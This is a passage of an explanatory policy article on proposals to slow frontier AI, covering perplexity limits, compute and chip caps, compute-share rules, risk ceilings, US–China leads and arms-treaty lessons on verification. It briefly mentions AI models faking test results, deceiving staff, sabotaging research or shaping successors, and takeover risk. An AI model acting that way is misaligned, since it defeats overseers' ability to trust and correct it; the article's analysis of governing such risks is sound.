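Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Developers use different test data and training data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It doesn't capture progress outside pre-training, especially from step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable.

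The last of these affects how far apart the limits should be. A model's loss is the unpredictable part of the data plus the model's avoidable error. If the unpredictable part is 0.60, a model whose loss falls from 0.76 to 0.68 halves its avoidable error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the unpredictable part is 0.40, the same drop cuts the avoidable error by less than a quarter, from 0.36 to 0.28. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the minimum, while each small reduction brings a larger increase in ability. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then allow larger and larger increases in ability.

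Losses are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose the logarithms in the formula add up to −800 for a passage of 1,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.80. If another company's tokenizer splits the same passage into 900 tokens and its model predicts the passage equally well, the loss is 0.89. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4's loss and 0.80. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

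Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem, but not the differences in data. A company whose programmers write in an unusual style might do badly on OpenAI's code and well on its own. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits it had little test data.

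The third weakness is the most serious for a limit. Mowshowitz points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through post-training and reasoning. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have slowed this progress. It would also have pushed developers further towards post-training, which the measure doesn't capture. If OpenAI's test set became the standard, a developer could leave most code out of pre-training and teach it later, so that its base model did badly on the test.

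Pre-training has become important again since then. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 was a huge improvement over GPT-5.2 and that the next internal model is better still. A limit on perplexity would have more effect now than in 2024, but it would still need to be combined with tests of the finished model. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include such tests.

Some critics object to the whole approach. O'Shei argues that perplexity can't be used to predict what a model will do when it has access to real systems. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model that has learned a common error will predict it well wherever it appears. Both points are true, but operation counts have the same weaknesses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for slowing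 AI down but thought it much better than computation, because so much progress comes from using computation more efficiently. His colleague Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around.

Pachocki considered publishing the figures worthwhile even though it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed common limits and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, and complained that Anthropic preferred tests of ability but had not named a specific alternative.

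Microsoft responded by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. The model got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, promised to share further results on a test set that both companies keep out of training. He was supporting openness about pre-training, which is a much smaller commitment than stopping at an agreed score. Still, researchers now have two models from different companies with nearly the same loss, so they can check whether the models' abilities are also similar.

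## What would an agreement to slow AI development limit?

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers build AI systems of a given ability. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed pacing in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist would pace development by limiting perplexity. Other proposals would each limit one of five other things.

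| Regulated quantity | Main figure proposed | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Ban above 10^24 to 10^27 | How large each run is, and where all the large clusters are |
| Production of chips that can train models | None allowed | What the chip factories make |
| Share of a company's computing power spent on making AI more capable | 5% to 15% | What each job was for |
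| Age of the AI models that help with AI research | At least nine months | Which model did the work |
| Assessed risk of an AI takeover | About 1% a month for each company | How likely an unprecedented event is |

### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. For MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It could last for decades. Its main limits are:

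- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and get approval in advance, and inspectors monitor them.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations for post-training.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a monitored facility.

People could keep using existing models of any size. The ban on training new models would start below the number of operations used to train some existing ones, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars. MIRI doesn't think today's models are dangerous enough to ban, but it says nobody knows how many operations would produce a superintelligence, and it compares the situation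 to driving towards a cliff in fog. It also expects training methods to improve in the one or two years before a treaty could take effect.

MIRI says 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, but it doesn't state what share of their peak speed it assumes. The figure implies that each chip performs

10^24 ÷ (16 × 730 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second

This is 50% of an H100's peak for 8-bit numbers, or 100% of its peak for 16-bit numbers. Only the first is realistic, so MIRI seems to assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. Scher and colleagues make the same assumption elsewhere when they estimate costs. With 16-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, the run would take four years.

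At the faster rate, the same 16 chips perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The cluster limit therefore works well against banned runs but poorly against undeclared runs of the size that inspectors are supposed to monitor. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

Other proposals allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a number for the ban. MIRI's is the lowest, and another is 10^25 operations. The other two, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, set the ban at 10^27 and would require a licence from 10^25. They would also limit processing speed, which gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run. A system running at the limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10^19 operations per second, would take about three years to reach 10^27 operations.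 At the limit in *Keep the Future Human*, 10^20 per second, it would take about four months.

A low cap is harder to enforce because a smaller facility can break it. The table combines the speed per chip implied by MIRI's figure with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on what outsiders can see.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
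| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | A large cooling plant, which satellites can spot |

To enforce a cap of 10^27, inspectors would mainly have to find buildings that are identifiable by satellite, while a cap of 10^24 would require them to find the containers as well. The estimate that detection gets much harder below 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

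A high cap has the opposite weakness. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that raising the threshold for a pause shortens the time a violator would need to get from that threshold to a dangerous system, partly because the best permitted models would help with the work. *The Closing Window* (2026), which proposes a similar cap without giving a number, says that inspectors can ignore inference only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Once such a model exists, they would have to check what models are doing even on small clusters.

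MIRI's treaty also bans research that would make training more efficient, because efficiency gains would gradually make a fixed cap outdated, like the thresholds in today's laws. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved runs used only methods from a permitted list. Scher and colleagues think this is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". This ban would be much harder to verify than the cap because developing an idea doesn't require a building or power supply.

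### Stop making the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Owners would gradually retire the old chips. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in the article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. They think the pause could last a decade or more.

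Inference doesn't change a model's parameters, so the designer of an inference-only chip can leave out or restrict some operations that training needs. A designer can also build an approved model's parameters into the circuits so that nobody can alter them. Such chips already exist, but few customers want a chip that runs only one model when a better one will appear within months. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

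The researchers chose this unit because so few companies can make advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company for its mirrors. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than under a cap on training runs. People could keep using today's AI, and the plan allows for internationally run sites where scientists could use training chips openly.

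The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. A million H100s, about 5% of the worldwide total, could perform 10^27 operations in 12 days at the speed used above. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. They also warn that the companies whose models win approval could become monopolists unless governments regulate them.

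An agreement would also need to define inference-only chips carefully. Nvidia's H20 showed that a chip that is merely slow at training can still do much of the inference that reinforcement learning needs, so it would be important to restrict inference-only chips to approved models. Holliday told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that designers could build in that restriction.

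### Shares of a company's computing power

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would let companies keep their chips but would limit what they use them for. Its August 2026 proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, include requiring each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable.

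The first minimum lets companies keep earning money while they slow down. Companies would agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI systems, to stop customer work from feeding back into research. Auditors with wide access inside each company would check the figures.

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, auditors would enforce the second minimum by checking only that the company had published its code and results. The group thinks a regulator couldn't reliably tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because the company knows far more about the work and most projects do some of both. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would have to publish the improvements, so its competitors would benefit without doing the work. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid publishing them,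 which would make that work less useful. The group would therefore start at about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum once the system worked. It still assumes that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of direct research.

In November, two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed a maximum instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027, and uses a hypothetical example to show what a 20% cap would change.

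| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Watching for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the "before" column the company also trains on some of what it produces for customers, which brings its capabilities total to 66%.

A limit on a share is not a limit on an amount. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% to 15% is back to its original amount after about 13 months:

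6 × log₂(66 ÷ 15) ≈ 13

The cut also slows progress by less than its size suggests, because research has diminishing returns. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of computing power, cutting computing power to a quarter only halves the speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

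The cap depends on audited records, which the group calls verified compute allocation disclosures. For each job, a company would log the chip-hours, who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the result fed into training. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check the totals. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every other kind of pacing needs such records too, since a rule about training runs or older models means little if some of a company's chips are unaccounted for.

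Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on the proposal's website that the basic version isn't robust enough to enforce a slowdown. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6 percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, and the 13 months above would shrink to about 10.

### Which research makes AI more capable?

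A cap on capabilities research requires defining that research, which the August plan was meant to avoid. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, the definition depends on purpose. Larsen and Dean include any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. To fall outside the definition, research must have minimal effects on capabilities. Larsen and Dean acknowledge many borderline cases, which two hypothetical projects illustrate.

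In the first, a company trains its programming model to stop faking test results. This is a safety project, because a model that deceives its users is dangerous. But customers will find the new model more useful, and it may do better work on the company's own research. Under Larsen and Dean's wording, the project counts as capabilities research and uses up part of the 15%. Under the August plan, it could count towards the safety minimum if the company published it. Larsen and Dean's stricter wording is easier to apply, but it makes some of the most practical safety work compete with ordinary product development for a small allowance.

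In the second project, a team writes difficult hacking problems to find out how dangerous a new model is. Testing the model on them is safety work. If another team later uses the same problems for reinforcement learning, they become training data and the work counts as capabilities research. An auditor who looked only at the first team's work would then misclassify it. The auditor could settle this case using the log, which records whether a job's output feeds into training.

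Publication would help with both. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe, say, 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If 5% of that computing power really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

If the true share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project from its description.

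### Pauses and older models

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's options is a temporary pause, during which companies may use their chips only to serve customers. An auditor wouldn't need to classify research, because none of it could use the chips. The group sees this as a stopgap. Staff could still work out how to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might prepare for the end of the pause.

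Whether a pause reduces risk depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that stops for a year while its computing power keeps growing. Waiting adds risk because a model of a given ability stays in use for longer. But the company then has more computing power, so it spends less time in the later, more dangerous stages. A pause at the very start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. The two effects cancel out if the pause begins at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the total risk.

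These figures assume that the danger of building a stronger model rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, rapid progress after the pause could cancel the benefit. Lifland worries about a similar rebound if a rule delays only training runs, because researchers could keep finding better methods and then apply them all at once when training resumes.

The AI Futures Project's other delay rule would apply permanently. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, but they could still sell newer models to the public. This would reverse the usual order, in which a company uses a model internally before releasing it. It would also delay when an AI system became capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

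The rule has more effect when progress is faster. If an index of AI ability rises by 15 points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind. If progress is three times as fast, the gap is about 34 points. Someone who doubts that AI will soon transform AI research can accept the rule easily, because they would expect it to change little.

An auditor would have to decide whether a model was helping with AI research when, for example, it fixed an engineer's code. The rule would also have to define when training finishes, because companies keep modifying their models after release. If small changes didn't restart the nine-month period, a company could make an old model much stronger through post-training, but if every change did, a company that corrected a fault would lose the use of the model for another nine months.

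### A ceiling on risk

All these quantities are proxies for danger, and the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the danger itself. Several outside assessors, each with the same access to a company as an employee, would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to a catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require that average to stay below a ceiling.

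Such a rule rewards anything that reduces risk. A company could comply by slowing down, by choosing a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its staff. A cap on computing power does not reward any of these steps. Most of the extra time it gains also comes early, but the group thinks extra time is most valuable later, when AI systems are more dangerous and can do more of the safety research.

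The example ceiling is roughly 1% a month for each company. The group starts from an illustrative guess that unrestricted development would carry a 75% risk of AI takeover over 18 months, and that good regulation could cut the risk to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies at the ceiling, and their risks independent, the total after *n* months is

1 − 0.99^(3n)

The total risk reaches 40% after 17 months. If slower development stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, and keeping it to 40% would require a monthly ceiling of about 0.6%. A monthly limit therefore doesn't cap the overall risk without a limit on how long the dangerous period lasts or how many companies take part.

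The group calls even a 1% monthly risk enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1% a month works out to about 14,000 times that per hour.

The bigger weakness is that nobody can measure the risk. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company breaks the rule, although two of the three think it is well within the limit. Nothing short of a disaster would show who was right. The AI Futures Project recognises that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. It therefore regards the ceiling as the best rule if a government carried it out well, but easier to corrupt than a cap on computing power.

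### How large a lead is enough?

A country that slows down alone may fall behind. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments, above all China's. Estimates of that lead depend on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because there would be less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months now, and 13 to 14 if China couldn't follow American work. Scher and colleagues thought an American pause would gain only about six months.

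ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. One alternative it examines is delaying only the release of new models, which wouldn't slow American research but would give Chinese companies less to learn from.

Better estimates may not resolve this. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be and got no clear answer. She argues that the implied answer is always "further", partly because people count Chinese strengths that matter little for the most advanced AI. If so, a rule that permits pacing once the lead is large enough would never take effect.

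*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) supports both sides of this argument. In its model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. A leader that paused alone for longer would be overtaken. The paper also finds that if the rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling or a rule requiring older models makes the leader's programme safer but raises the risk for the world. Both rules slow the leader most at the end, when the rival can catch up by building a highly capable system of its own.

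These percentages rest on assumed figures and depend heavily on when the danger is assumed to end. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7% if the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes, but only to 79%, hardly better than racing, if each country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's main question is whether two countries that agree to pause could keep trusting each other. His answer depends on how long the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed work. The follower advances in two ways:

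speed = own research + *δ* × (leader's ability − follower's ability)

The second part is what it learns from the leader, and it shrinks as the gap closes. If *u* is the ratio of the second part to the first when the leader stops, and the follower's own research runs at a steady rate, then

time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With *u* = 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind needs a year to draw level.

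During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats in the second year has far more of it than one that cheats on the first day, and closes the same gap in less time.

Inspectors then have to be quicker. Suppose they detect a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the leader has *w* months to respond. The chance of catching the follower in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, cheating stops being worthwhile when *m* is at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Inspections cost money, and both countries would rather race than pay for a rate above 0.056.

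| Month of the pause | Months for a cheating follower to catch up | Inspection rate needed | Highest rate both will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the countries never agree. If both sides also commit to verified safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's long-term plan includes a five-year pause.

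The exact months mean little, because Gan had no evidence for the values he chose for how much each country cares about survival and winning. His main example also keeps the leader's opportunity to cheat fixed, although it might grow as well. He treats being overtaken as decisive, but in his simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule after a 36-month pause still reaches the final stage first. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

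The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If an agreement freezes AI ability but lets computing power grow, a country that cheats can catch up faster the longer the agreement has lasted. Detecting cheating within a year might be soon enough at first but too late later, even if nobody had broken the agreement in the meantime. On this reasoning, the hardwired pause has an advantage over a cap on training runs or research shares, because a country can't shorten its catch-up time this way if its stock of training chips isn't growing.

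### Doubts about pacing itself

Tim Fist and Saif Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group that generally wants faster innovation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research. They are less sure how much this automation would speed up AI as a whole or how dangerous it would be, and they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. A badly designed rule could concentrate power in a few companies or put careful developers at a disadvantage.

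If pacing did become necessary, they would first define the level at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. The government would wait until AI crossed that level before encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This resembles the AI Futures Project's shares, but takes effect only after a trigger. It avoids slowing down too early, but somebody has to recognise the level in time. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. The discussion also covered how much an 18-month pause might set back cancer cures, and whether making companies liable for harm would work instead.

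Delay has drawbacks, and a proposal based only on the risk of catastrophe leaves them out. MIRI acknowledges them, including lost benefits from AI, losses to industry and the end of the American lead, but considers them acceptable because it thinks extinction is likely otherwise. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely could reasonably accept the audited disclosures and reject the ban on training.

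Pacing's supporters also disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate programming. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would start aggressive pacing now, while others think starting now would be neutral or only slightly useful. They all favour trying moderate limits immediately, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%.

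Several people have moved on to how a government would pace AI development. ChinaTalk names Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who published *Putting Pacing Into Practice* in November, among those who have set out how the United States might do so. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei's second essay describes five things AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic has already taken towards them on its own. Despite their doubts, Fist and Khan want the government to fund better verification technology now, because even their own conditional version would be impossible without that preparation.

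## Which lessons from arms treaties carry over to AI thresholds?

Members of an AI agreement will have to change its threshold as training methods improve. Ordinary treaty amendments are slow because governments have to ratify them, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Several arms treaties therefore include a quicker route for technical changes.

### Changing a definition after signature

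The American and Soviet (later Russian) strategic arms treaties relied on standing commissions with a delegation from each side, and both sides had to agree on any decision. New START's commission could change the treaty's protocol, which contained the definitions, but only if the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. Other changes needed ratification. Russia postponed the session planned for Cairo in November 2022, and the commission did not meet again before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

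The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles and allowed defences against shorter-range ones, but did not define the difference. An earlier commission began talks on the dividing line in November 1993. In September 1997 the parties signed a text that permitted interceptors that flew at up to 3 km per second, provided nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 km per second or further than 3,500 km. President Clinton never sent the text to the Senate, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

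The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for changing its annexes, which include the lists of chemicals, than for amending its main text. The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, which takes a two-thirds majority. If it recommends a change and no member state objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after members are notified of its approval. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all members, where two-thirds of those voting can adopt it if there is no consensus. An amendment to the main text, which contains the definition of a chemical weapon, fails if even one member votes against it.

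The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold itself after consulting national experts. The European Parliament (by a majority of all its members) or the Council of national governments (by a qualified majority) can block the change within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put a draft AI treaty on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article III* lets the Director-General, who heads the treaty's agency, change the limits on training and cluster size immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours before it votes, much like the conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes another version in which the council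 initially consists of the United States and China and must be unanimous. If that council had to confirm an emergency change, either country could make the change lapse after 30 days by refusing to approve it.

The last column of the table shows what these delays would mean for an AI threshold if training efficiency tripled every year.

| Procedure | Who decides | Vote | Time | Efficiency gain meanwhile |
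|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence commission, 1993–97 | Both governments, then ratification | Both must agree | 3 years 10 months to signature; never in force | 67 times |
| Chemical annexes, no objection | Executive Council, then all members | Two-thirds of the council, and no objection | About a year | 3 times |
| Chemical annexes, Novichok case | Conference of all members | Consensus, or two-thirds | 20 months | 6 times |
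| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Majority of commissioners, with a possible veto | 3 to 6 months after the Commission adopts it | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Draft AI treaty, emergency change | Director-General, then Executive Council | None for the first 30 days | Immediate | None |

The faster procedures require governments to give up more control. The European Commission can act quickly because it regulates companies and does not need a rival power's consent. Even so, by April 2026 it had not committed to updating its threshold. The draft AI treaty would let one official change limits on two rival powers, which none of the arms treaties above allows. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II* also lets the agency's work change the scope of "dangerous AI activities". A government might accept a Director-General's power to lower a numerical limit for a month but refuse to let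 an agency redefine the banned activity.

The best precedent for changing a treaty's numerical limits by vote is an environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Two-thirds of its members can tighten the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, provided the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The change binds all members after six months, without ratification, and they have used this procedure several times to phase out chemicals sooner. But a country that gave up those chemicals did not risk falling behind a military rival.

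*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. If progress is threefold each year, the cap could become three times as permissive between meetings.

### When should a limit be relaxed?

A government that joins will also want to know how the limit ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight treaties or pairs of treaties, including START I, the Washington naval treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specified what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave before then.

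Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and he grades possible conditions for raising the cap. His "accuracy" grade is for how well a condition reflects whether AI has become safe to develop.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap stays | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
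| A country withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations advance enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The most accurate condition is hard to write down. Finke considers requiring a capable model that expert testers can't trick into harmful output. In one trial, no tester broke the system on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours, but when the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the condition were based on incidents instead, someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one.

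He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If the parties can't agree on them by then, they can extend the cap by two years or let it end. Finke could not grade this option for accuracy or verifiability, since nobody knows what the organisation would propose. The option also favours a country that wants the cap to end, which could reject both the conditions and the extension.

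A country could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke includes this exit in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Under the stricter Washington treaty, no country could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934.

### Do simple limits last longer?

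Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that simplicity is a major advantage in arms control. In wartime, countries have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The successes include the bans on landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, while the main failures are the rules for submarines and bombers. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

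Arms treaties can also leave loopholes. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, released the gas from canisters instead.

START I is a good test of this argument because its rules on warheads and throw-weight were among the most complicated arms limits ever agreed. The United States and Russia both met its final limits by the December 2001 deadline, and the treaty ran for its full 15 years. The Biological Weapons Convention is a short, complete ban, yet the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. Lamberth and Scharre concede that the American–Soviet treaties are an exception, and explain that these treaties needed only two parties and limited what countries built in peacetime. An AI agreement led by the United States and China might share both advantages.

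Their comparison also doesn't separate the simplicity of a ban from the usefulness of the weapon. They observe that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable, and armies can usually manage without landmines or gas. The total bans on those weapons may have lasted for that reason.

The evidence favors a rule that gives a clear answer in each case, even if the rule is long. Under START I, an inspector could count the warheads on a missile and compare the result with a set number. NATO's 1997 promise not to permanently station "substantial combat forces" was short, but NATO and Russia could not agree on what it covered. An AI threshold of 10^25 operations is also short, and it is clear only if it includes detailed counting rules.

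Lamberth and Scharre also suggest limiting things that outsiders can see. Countries worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, because inspectors can't tell whether a drone is intelligent and its owner could update the software after the inspection.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, pointed out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results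 of scientific measurement.

Seismologists could help estimate the chance that inspectors would reach the site of a secret test, but their expertise could not settle how high that chance needed to be. Suppose a country has 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 14% chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven have a 31% chance. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would do better.

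Daley expects the same argument over AI. If the United States and China agreed to declare all training runs above a certain size, they would still have to decide how small a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of a test ban used to stress that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but the difficulty depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

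Daley argues that a stronger monitoring system can make agreement harder. Even summary reports of chip use can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing centres are, and a rival can store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected country therefore provides less data. This leaves more doubt about cheating, so the other side demands more access.

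His main remedy is to let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants joint technical tests before governments settle their positions. Scientists from many countries spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban treaty, a pace he thinks is far too slow for AI. The joint measurements of nuclear explosions in 1988 are a more encouraging precedent, because the 150-kiloton limit was ratified two years later.

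Daley still thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of power. He treats compute as a warning sign that will have to change as models gain more ability from inference. He also proposes that the two countries give advance notice of large runs, which would be a smaller commitment than a ceiling.

### Would China cheat?

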